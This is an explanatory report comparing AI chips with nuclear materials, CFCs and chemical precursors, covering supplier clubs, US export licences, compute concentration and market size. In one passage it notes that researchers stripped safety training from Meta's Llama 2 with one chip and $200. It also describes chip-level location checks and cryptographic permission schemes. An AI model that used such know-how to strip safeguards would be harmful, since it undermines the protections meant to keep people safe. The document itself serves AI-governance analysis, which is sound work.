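# Where AI chips differ from nuclear materials, CFCs and chemical precursors, and what that means for control by supplier states

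## What is a supplier club, and what did the nuclear, CFC and chemical clubs control?

A supplier club is a small group of producing states that coordinate what they sell, to whom and on what conditions. Since the 1970s one such group has set common terms for trade in nuclear materials and equipment, and since 1985 another has done the same for chemicals that a state can use to make poison gas. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that destroy the ozone layer, also had few producers, and a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, ended nearly all production of them. AI chips are the data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, on which companies train and run large AI models. They too come from very few producers, so people who want governments to control AI often propose these earlier arrangements as models.

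A supplier club has few powers of its own. Its members agree on a control list, the published list of goods that need a licence before export, and on the conditions a buyer must meet. Each government then writes the list into its own law and decides on each sale itself. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a chapter of an online course, describes the members as mainly exporters and holders of key technology, who also tell one another which licences they have refused. They have a commercial reason to share this information, because a state that refuses a sale on its own may lose the business to a competitor while the buyer still gets the goods. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a disarmament institute in Vienna, presents the nuclear rules as a common standard among countries that compete for the same world market.

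A supplier club depends on there being few producers and on buyers being unable to quickly make the good themselves. Wilse-Samson, in *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, treats these conditions as concentration and difficulty of substitution, and points out that concentration alone gives little power because new producers can sometimes replace an interrupted supply fast. If a good is easy to make, refusing to supply it mostly encourages the buyer to start making it. Advanced chips are hard to start making, since a plant costs $15–20 billion and takes three to five years to build and test.

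### Nuclear materials: the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The nuclear controls grew out of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless safeguards apply. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not list the equipment. According to *Export controls* (2026), fifteen states that supplied nuclear goods, or expected to, met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. This Zangger Committee worked out what the phrase covered and produced the Trigger List, so named because exporting anything on it triggers inspection by the International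 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A buyer also had to promise not to use the goods for explosives, and to impose the same terms on anyone to whom it re-exported them.

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, without safeguards. The Zangger list was poorly suited to preventing a repeat, because it bound only parties to the NPT, and France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and disliked anything tied to it. That July Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, and his planning staff came up with the idea of a separate meeting of suppliers. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and deliberately kept the group small.

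This "London Club" became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Fifteen governments backed its guidelines by the time the IAEA published them in February 1978. Being a supplier did not guarantee membership. The members considered Australia, which had uranium to sell, but left it out because they would then have had to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. Today the NSG has 48 participating governments, including Russia, which has taken part since 1974, and China, which joined in 2004. The Zangger Committee still exists alongside it and had 39 members as of May 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

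The 1978 guidelines had their own trigger list and added further terms of sale. Buyers had to physically protect imported material, and they needed the supplier's consent to pass certain items on or to enrich uranium above 20 percent in an imported plant. Suppliers promised restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material. Canada, Britain and the United States most wanted full-scope safeguards, which would bar sales unless the buyer opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it built itself. France would not accept this condition, and the guidelines left it out. The full group stopped meeting after September 1977.

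Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly opened British archives to argue that the NSG became a working regime only in 1991–92, although histories usually treat it as one from the 1970s on. His main evidence is the case of Pakistan. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices used in lifts and other everyday machinery. Certain high-frequency inverters can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but no nuclear list covered them. With no supplier club meeting, Britain restricted its own exports and approached other governments separately, first five that it believed made the devices, then six more that it thought might. It did not approach a longer list of countries that could have made them if they wished, including the Soviet Union, China and Brazil. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

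Stewart thinks that a group still in session would probably have been the main forum for dealing with such goods. That is plausible, but his own documents give some reason to doubt it. British officials avoided the group partly because the Soviet Union was a member and they feared giving Moscow an opening with Pakistan. They also knew that France preferred informal approaches. Regular meetings would not have changed either of these things. The Pakistani case better supports the narrower point that a list of purpose-built nuclear equipment does little to stop a buyer of ordinary industrial parts.

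Iraq was a larger case of the same problem. After the 1991 Gulf War it became clear that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a secret weapons programme, largely by acquiring dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and using them to build items on the Trigger List. In March 1991 the NSG met in The Hague, its first full meeting in almost fourteen years. France was by then ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply for significant new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. They also adopted a second list, for dual-use goods, covering 67 categories according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a reference page from NTI, a Washington non-profit. In the same period, they began meeting annually and set up a system for circulating licence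 refusals.

In 2004 the members added a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows they are meant for a forbidden use or its government tells it so. Catch-all controls are a kind of end-use control, which requires a licence based on how a good will be used rather than what it is.

The group decides everything by consensus, so any of its 48 members can block a change. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it never votes on a licence. Notices of refusal hold members to a common line. Once a government has refused a dual-use sale and told the others, they undertake not to approve the same transfer without consulting it first. When members debate adding an item to the dual-use list, they consider whether proliferators have sought it, whether controlling it is feasible and useful, how many suppliers there are, and how large the non-nuclear market is.

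Members share a wide common standard but have applied it unevenly. Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a power plant to India in 1994 soon drew complaints that it was ignoring the new condition. More recently, the war in Ukraine has made it harder to reach the consensus that decisions require. Brockmann and Héau, in *The multilateral export control regimes*, report that members could not agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023, although they did agree on small technical changes to both lists.

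### CFCs: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a legally binding treaty, open to every state, that limits what its parties make and use at home as well as what they trade. It is therefore not a supplier club, but this report includes it because it worked like one. A few firms and states made most of the world's CFCs, so a deal that included them covered most of the supply.

The American chemical company DuPont made 20 to 25 percent of the world's CFCs, according to the environmental researcher Peter Montague. The other main centre of production was Western Europe. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) put the European Community's production, including imports, of the two most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, at 300,144 tonnes in 1981, down 8 percent from 1976. There were few enough makers that a single accounting firm could compile a year's figures for the Chemical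 Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982).

Scientific evidence prompted the treaty. Researchers had suspected since the 1970s that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and in the mid-1980s they found a seasonal loss of about 40 percent of the ozone over the South Pole. DuPont cited this discovery when it backed worldwide limits on production. Representatives of 46 nations adopted the treaty in September 1987, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

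The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) could not enter into force without the big users, most of which were also the big producers. It needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Nearly every country joined later, with trade bans on non-members and payments to poorer members as inducements.

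The original list had eight entries, five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals for fighting fires. For the CFCs the treaty set dates:

- from July 1989, industrial countries hold their consumption at the 1986 level
- from July 1993, they cut it by 20 percent
- from July 1998, they cut it by 50 percent

In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up from 2000 to January 1996, with exceptions for a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

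The parties could move that fast partly because of their voting rule. They try for consensus, but under the 1987 text a two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts on a substance already on the list if its members accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision bound all parties, including those that had voted against it. Neither the NSG nor the Australia Group has a similar rule.

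Parties must also report their figures every year, and others can read them. UNEP (1991), a report by the treaty's secretariat at the United Nations Environment Programme, compared CFC consumption in 1986 and 1989 for each party with complete data and listed which had complied. Within each country, the duty fell on a small number of companies. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave an allowance to every firm that had made or imported CFCs in a baseline year, then cut the allowances annually until they reached zero. Firms could trade allowances, but the seller gave up slightly more than the buyer received, so each trade lowered the total. The EPA had to monitor only producers and importers, not the millions of people who owned refrigerators.

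### Chemical precursors: the Australia Group

Precursors here are the chemicals used to make a chemical weapon. According to the Australia Group's *History*, a United Nations team found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and that it had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several governments imposed their own controls, but these differed from country to country, and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to make the controls match, and in June 1985 fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels.

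Australia has chaired the group ever since. It now has 42 member countries and the European Union. India was the last to join, in 2018. Russia is not a member, though it belongs to the other three export control regimes (the NSG, one for missiles and one for conventional arms). A candidate has to make, export or transship the listed goods, so a country that only buys them cannot join. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, sees this emphasis on goods as a weakness, because concern has shifted from chemical shipments towards know-how shared through research cooperation.

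The Australia Group keeps five lists. One covers precursors, two cover equipment for chemical and for biological production, and two cover dangerous organisms and toxins. Its *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) has 91 entries. Some are obscure, but many are bulk products of the chemical industry, such as sodium cyanide, hydrogen fluoride and triethanolamine. The first is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. *Chemical weapons a guide*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that ink makers use it widely as a solvent. An older version of the list, the Federation of American Scientists' *Australia Group Export Controls* (1995), gives a commercial use for each chemical, and insecticides, plastics and flame retardants appear repeatedly.

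This group also decides by consensus. Between meetings, the chair can circulate a proposal, which passes if no member objects by a deadline. Each country issues its own licences under a "no undercut" policy, meant to stop one member from selling what another has just refused to sell. Brockmann finds that the group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other regimes have, and attributes this to its members' more similar political outlooks. Even so, it has had no major reform in ten years.

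The group did not stop a network of Western suppliers from helping Libya to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Its members tightened their controls after the network was exposed in the late 1980s. Nobody can say how many purchases the lists have prevented, since a buyer who expects a refusal may never apply, but the Australia Group (2026) reports that many countries outside the group use the lists in their own export controls. Albania and Montenegro formally pledged to follow them in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier.

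The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993, after the Australia Group had formed. It bans the weapons themselves, and every member of the group belongs to it. The CWC sorts chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how much ordinary industry needs them. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 includes substances that factories use in bulk. The Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* describes the group's controls as a way for members to carry out their treaty duty not to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. The group's list also includes chemicals that are not on the treaty's schedules. Of its 91 precursors, 40 have a schedule number, 25 are marked as not scheduled, and the other 26 have no entry in the schedule column.

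### AI chips and the American licence

No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish. American firms do most of the design. Nvidia is the central supplier of data-centre processors, and AMD is its main competitor among companies that sell chips to any buyer. Both depend on design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases much of its case for governing AI through hardware on this concentration. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit.

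The factories depend in turn on equipment from abroad. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply tools for etching, coating and inspection. Japanese firms also lead in silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) stresses that the equipment makers complement and cannot replace one another. A plant needs the full set of equipment, along with spare parts and visiting engineers.

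The AI chip supply chain has tighter bottlenecks, by number of firms, than the nuclear club ever had. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the NSG's list, whereas many steps in the chip chain have a single company. It places those companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state that holds an irreplaceable step in chipmaking can therefore impose an embargo more or less alone, whereas a nuclear embargo can fail if one supplier defects.

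The comparison holds only for the most advanced chips, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that monitoring chip production is quite feasible, but acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that plants for frontier chips are too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. It also recommends tracking chipmaking equipment, in case weaker chips come to matter.

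American export licences have so far been the main control on AI chips. An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The exporter checks whether the product is on the control list, then checks the destination and the buyer. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can block a shipment from Taiwan.

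BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the main American threshold of 4,800. The chief dates are these:

- **October 2022:** BIS requires a licence for sales to China of chips that reach this threshold and also have fast links to other chips. It restricts equipment for making advanced chips as well.
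- **October 2023:** BIS drops the test for fast links, after Nvidia had designed slower-linked versions for China, and extends the licence requirement to dozens more countries.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing scheme with ceilings for many countries. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
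- **January 2026:** A new rule opens some sales to China to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** A further rule follows, with consequences for computing power that customers rent over a network.

The table sets AI chips beside the goods that the older arrangements controlled.

| Good | Producers | Physical form | Main civilian use | Does use consume it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials and equipment | 48 governments in the NSG; 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good | Uranium, plutonium and heavy water; reactors, centrifuges and their parts | Generating electricity | Reactors use up fuel, but spent fuel contains plutonium; equipment lasts for decades |
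| CFCs | A few large firms; DuPont alone made 20–25% of world output | Gases and volatile liquids | Refrigeration, foams and spray cans | Yes: they escape into the air, at once from a spray can and after years from a refrigerator |
| Chemical weapons precursors | Many chemical firms; 42 countries and the EU in the Australia Group | Bulk liquids, solids and gases | Plastics, inks, insecticides and flame retardants | Mostly: reactions turn them into other substances |
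| AI chips | One firm fabricates the large majority of the most advanced | Processors packaged with memory and mounted in servers | Training and running AI models | No: a chip keeps working for years |

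## Why are AI chips compared with uranium, CFCs and chemical precursors?

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. They can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but computing power requires machines that someone has to build, ship and install. People who compare AI chips with uranium, CFCs or chemical precursors start from this difference. Governments could not erase the knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb or make a nerve agent, or monitor every refrigerator owner, but they could monitor the much smaller number of suppliers of the physical materials.

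### Why compute looks controllable

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and sixteen co-authors make the fullest version of the case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few firms produce it.

Large AI systems are detectable because they need so much hardware and electricity. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, and satellites can pick out most buildings of that size. There has been a lot of construction since, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that all AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025. An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial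 site, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two people also cannot use the same computing power at the same moment. A published algorithm has neither property. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

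Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips, and each model of chip has a known speed. This permits a calculation much like one that nuclear inspectors make. For a plant that enriches uranium, they estimate the breakout time, the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The same sum works for a cluster of chips and a training run of a given size. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations per second, and the paper assumes that developers get about 30 percent of that in practice. The 20,000 chips in Amazon's cluster would then manage:

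20,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this cluster could do it in 39 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) required developers to report to the government, would take 195 days. This calculation is less informative for AI than for uranium, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb of a given design stays the same.

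### How few producers, and how few chips

Belfield concludes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. He bases this on the number of makers, which is 6 to 59 for each dual-use nuclear good but only one to three at many steps of chipmaking. AI chips are also fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made, so a club of supplier states could restrict them without restricting the chips in phones, cars and laptops.

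Belfield and the earlier paper both take the range of 6 to 59 from *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (2019), a 480-page handbook edited by James Doyle, but neither gives a chapter or page. The range may come from Ian Stewart's chapter on clandestine procurement networks.

Even if the range is right, it does not support Belfield's conclusion about fissile material. The range covers makers of dual-use goods, which are likely to have more makers than other nuclear goods, and Belfield compares them with the narrowest steps in chipmaking. A fairer comparison would use the number of suppliers of enriched uranium or complete centrifuges. A suppliers' club also works through governments, so six firms in one country need only one licensing office. Production outside the club's membership weakens its control. King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use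 goods* (2016) counted makers of some of these goods in countries that do not belong to the NSG. By this measure, chips do look easier to control than dual-use goods, because the firms at the narrowest steps are in the United States and a few friendly states.

The 1 in 400,000 figure is an estimate for 2022 (the underlying 0.00026 percent is closer to 1 in 385,000). AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips that year. Both shares are now badly out of date. According to Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 36-fold over three years, though part of that growth came from faster chips rather than more chips.

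Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2025. They also used over 90 percent, by value, of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A limit on either of these two would therefore affect little besides AI chips, whereas a limit on advanced logic would affect many other products. This makes memory and packaging the obvious candidates if a club of supplier states wants a narrow control.

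### The proposal to treat chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium, and names the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group as models. It argues that chips resemble fissile material and chemical precursors because they are hard to make and because the quantity matters. More compute gives a more capable model, much as more fissile material can give a bomb a larger yield. The paper cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

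The plan begins with licences, which would require a seller to identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Buyers with a good record could earn an exemption, provided they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, would monitor the site. When an owner declared a chip broken or obsolete, someone would verify its disposal so that it could not be secretly resold.

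Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to have built-in features that help enforce controls, which is impossible with uranium. A chip could measure how long signals take to reach it from several known places to establish its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic permission. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these features would not be perfectly secure and regard them as a supplement to export controls. In this respect, chips may be easier to control than anything the older supplier groups dealt with.

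The plan has a narrower purpose than the American licences, which mainly restrict China. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. This fits the nuclear precedent fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union could both belong to the London Club because neither wanted more countries to get nuclear weapons.

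The correlation between compute and test scores shows that more compute generally produces a better model, but it doesn't show how little compute a dangerous model would need. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the number used for GPT-4. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives this example and concludes that controls on compute suit large general models and may miss small specialised ones.

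AI chips are compared with chemical precursors because both are inputs with many harmless uses, so an exporter has to ask who is buying and why. They are compared with CFCs because the government controlled CFCs through a few producers and importers. Belfield suggests a similar approach for chips and thinks an international registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

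### A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium

An instruction to treat AI chips like nuclear goods is incomplete, because nuclear controls cover very different things. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list alone includes both uranium and the plants that enrich it.

An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI development with the production of enriched uranium. Miners dig up uranium ore and process it into a powder called yellowcake, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched uranium for reactors or highly enriched uranium for bombs. Similarly, a factory turns raw materials into chips, which a developer uses to train a model that falls below or above some dangerous level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders can potentially monitor each stage.

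According to the appendix, the two chains do not quite match. Uranium is the material that an enrichment plant processes, while a chip is the equipment that processes data. A footnote therefore suggests comparing a single chip to a centrifuge, the machine that spins uranium gas to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

The footnote's comparison of chips to centrifuges is better. A centrifuge lasts for years and makes the dangerous material without being dangerous itself. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, if the operators keep enriching, for a bomb. Chips are also durable machines, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a harmful one.

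A country that sells reactor fuel can refuse the next delivery if the buyer misbehaves, but once it sells centrifuges, the buyer has the ability to enrich uranium. The NSG's members saw this danger and promised restraint in selling the machines. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them so quickly.

AI chips are also harder to inspect than nuclear materials. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so customs officers can detect a shipment and inspectors can check a declared stock by measuring the material. Chips emit no such signal, according to the appendix. An inspector in a data centre could count the machines but couldn't tell by looking at them which model they were training.

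The largest difference is in the product. An enrichment plant has to make every kilogram of enriched uranium separately, and a bomb uses it up. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. According to the appendix, this has no nuclear parallel. Bomb designs are also easy to copy, but a thief who has one still needs the fissile material, and several programmes have stalled because they had no more than a blueprint. A thief who has a model's weights doesn't need to train the model, which is the expensive step. Safety training offers little protection after a theft. The paper cites researchers who removed it from Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model (anyone can download it and run it), with one chip and $200.

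A club of chip-supplying states might still limit how widely a leaked model is used, because models need chips to run as well as to train. Amazon once estimated that running models made up 90 percent of its machine-learning workload. The club could not prevent all use, since one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving a great many users takes thousands. A finished nuclear bomb, by contrast, works without centrifuges, so restricting their supply would not limit its use.

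Unlike uranium centrifuges, which have a single job, AI chips do whatever calculations their owners want, and almost all of their buyers are ordinary businesses. The words "especially designed or prepared" therefore fit centrifuges more easily than chips. Commercially, AI chips are more like the inverters that Pakistan bought for its enrichment programme, since inverters of the same kind also drove lifts.

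### Whether the differences sink the comparison

Some critics think the nuclear analogy should be dropped. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that AI is useful across the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. It also argues that an export cartel works only if its members control something others can't get without them. It says plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition but chips do not, because smugglers already take large numbers of chips to China and Chinese firms may learn to make their own.

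This is a fair warning about chips, but it overstates how well the nuclear supplier group controlled access. Uranium ore was never confined to the group's members, since the founders left out Australia and other sellers. The ability to enrich uranium was scarce, but Pakistan acquired it within a few years using purchased parts. Smuggling shows that controls can be evaded, and nuclear controls were evaded too. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls give the country imposing them time before competitors catch up. A more useful comparison is how long each supplier group could delay a determined buyer, since none of the older groups blocked access completely.

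AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, since even one crude bomb changes a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. The article counts this against the analogy, but the difference makes chip controls easier in one way and harder to justify in another. Nuclear suppliers have failed if they let through enough material for a single bomb, while chip suppliers can let through several thousand chips and still leave the target state well behind. But because there is no clear threshold that chip controls keep the target from crossing, it is hard to show that they were worth the losses to exporters.

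*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepts more of the comparison. It agrees that a bomb and a large language model both need finite physical inputs, and that few actors have enough compute. But it objects that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while AI does not. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for their reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

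Klyman and Piliero are right about AI, but the line they draw for nuclear technology is partly a product of policy. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make weapons-grade uranium, which is why those American arrangements ask the buyer to give up enrichment. The line holds because governments agreed to draw it one step before the dangerous activity, at a point that outsiders could check. A line for chips would need such a point too, such as the size of a cluster. Klyman and Piliero think governments can control who has the compute to build the most advanced models, but they doubt that anything can stop those models from spreading afterwards.

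Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is less concerned about such differences. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them did not need the two technologies to be closely alike. Some borrowed concepts such as deterrence, some used the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments had once seriously considered international control of a technology, and others looked for mistakes to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan for AI that favours one country could meet the same response. Hatz also considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

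The number of works doesn't show that the analogy is sound, because Hatz included only those that set out to learn something from the nuclear case, and people who saw nothing to learn would mostly be missing. But the point about differences still holds, and it suggests a way to use the older clubs without arguing over whether chips are "like" uranium. For each lesson, one can ask what made it work in the original case and check whether that condition holds for chips.

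The American allowances for CFCs worked because there were few producers to monitor and because CFCs eventually escape into the air, so cutting production also reduced the amount in use. AI chips also have few producers, but the chips already in data centres keep working after the factories stop. A production cap would therefore limit growth in the number of chips in use but would not reduce the total for years.

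## Does a very large civilian market make chips too costly to restrict?

A supplier club gives up money whenever it refuses a sale, and AI chips bring in far more than the goods the older clubs controlled. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double its sales in the same quarter a year earlier. In the whole year to January 2023, its data-centre sales were $15.0 billion. The $107.6 billion includes the cables and switches that link chips together, which have made up 15 to 20 percent of data-centre sales in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the group estimates chip sales.

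### How the markets compare

The CFC market was tiny compared with the market for AI chips. DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs in 1987, roughly 2 percent of its revenue. If the company made 20 to 25 percent of the world's CFCs, world sales that year were $2.4–3 billion, or about $7–9 billion in 2026 dollars. Nvidia now takes in that much from data centres in about a week.

Nuclear trade is harder to total because the NSG's lists run from uranium to machine tools, and customs codes only partly match them. For a sense of scale, the world's reactors need around 67,000 tonnes of uranium a year, equivalent to about 174 million pounds of uranium oxide, the form in which mines sell it. At $80 a pound, that is about $14 billion. This figure leaves out enrichment, reactors and dual-use machinery, but includes uranium that never crosses a border.

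The customs codes are also a poor guide to trade in the Australia Group's precursors. Many of these precursors go almost entirely to ordinary factories, in an industry with worldwide sales of more than $5 trillion a year. The listed chemicals account for a small part of those sales, but the industry that depends on them is many times larger than the AI chip business. So a supplier club already controls goods that a huge civilian industry needs. AI chips are new in that the controlled good itself brings in hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

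### How the Australia Group spares ordinary trade

Australia Group members control exports of thiodiglycol even though it has civilian uses as an ink solvent and in textile dyeing. A short chemical step turns it into mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat supplied Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of it, and later said he had thought it was for the textile industry. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes.

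The group's members responded by requiring a licence for sales of thiodiglycol rather than banning them, so an official can check the buyer and the quantity and approve the sale if both make sense. According to Brockmann, the guidelines commit members not to impede chemical trade that could not contribute to weapons, and let each government speed up licences for cases it considers safe. The guidelines also allow for free trade within the European Union's single market.

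Exemptions remove many other sales from the system. Under the American and European versions of the list, a mixture generally needs no licence if each listed chemical makes up 30 percent or less of its weight. For some chemicals, including thiodiglycol, the limit is 10 percent when the buyer's country has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Consumer goods packed for retail sale are also exempt. Under the catch-all control, an exporter still needs a licence for an exempt product if they know the customer wants it for weapons.

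Chip controls can copy some of this. Governments can already exempt sales among friendly countries from licences, and they can approve trusted buyers quickly. The limit on mixtures is harder to copy. Recovering a pure chemical from a diluted product takes work, so a buyer of ink gains little. But AI chips collected in many small lots are the same as chips bought all at once, and the buyer only needs to connect them.

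### What the sellers give up

When a club restricts a large market, it can lose revenue, have more transactions to license and check, and harm lawful buyers. These burdens do not necessarily rise together, and for chips the lost revenue has so far been smaller than it looks.

Epoch AI estimates that the versions of its chips that Nvidia made for China accounted for around 15 percent of its sales while it could legally export them. The same share of its sales in the October 2026 quarter would have been about $16 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China that quarter were $2.4 billion, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. On this simple comparison, Nvidia missed out on almost $14 billion of revenue in three months, which is more than the world spent on CFCs in a year.

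But this overstates the loss from American controls, partly because China's government was also blocking purchases. Another reason is that demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026. A chip that Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese company will therefore usually go to another buyer. That is probably why Nvidia's data-centre sales could more than double in a year when it sold very little to China.

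The rules also allow Nvidia to sell weaker products to China. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, it will earn far more from these cards than it did from its licensed AI chips.

A club could not ask for a complete phase-out on the same terms, though. DuPont could stop making CFCs and keep 98 percent of its business, whereas data-centre products brought in 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia can afford to refuse one large country because the rest of the world is buying its chips.

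### The H20 and H200 decisions

The United States has changed its policy several times on how much control to give up for sales. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to comply with American limits, and began shipping it in February 2024. Epoch AI cites analysts who put that year's shipments at about 1 million chips, worth over $12 billion.

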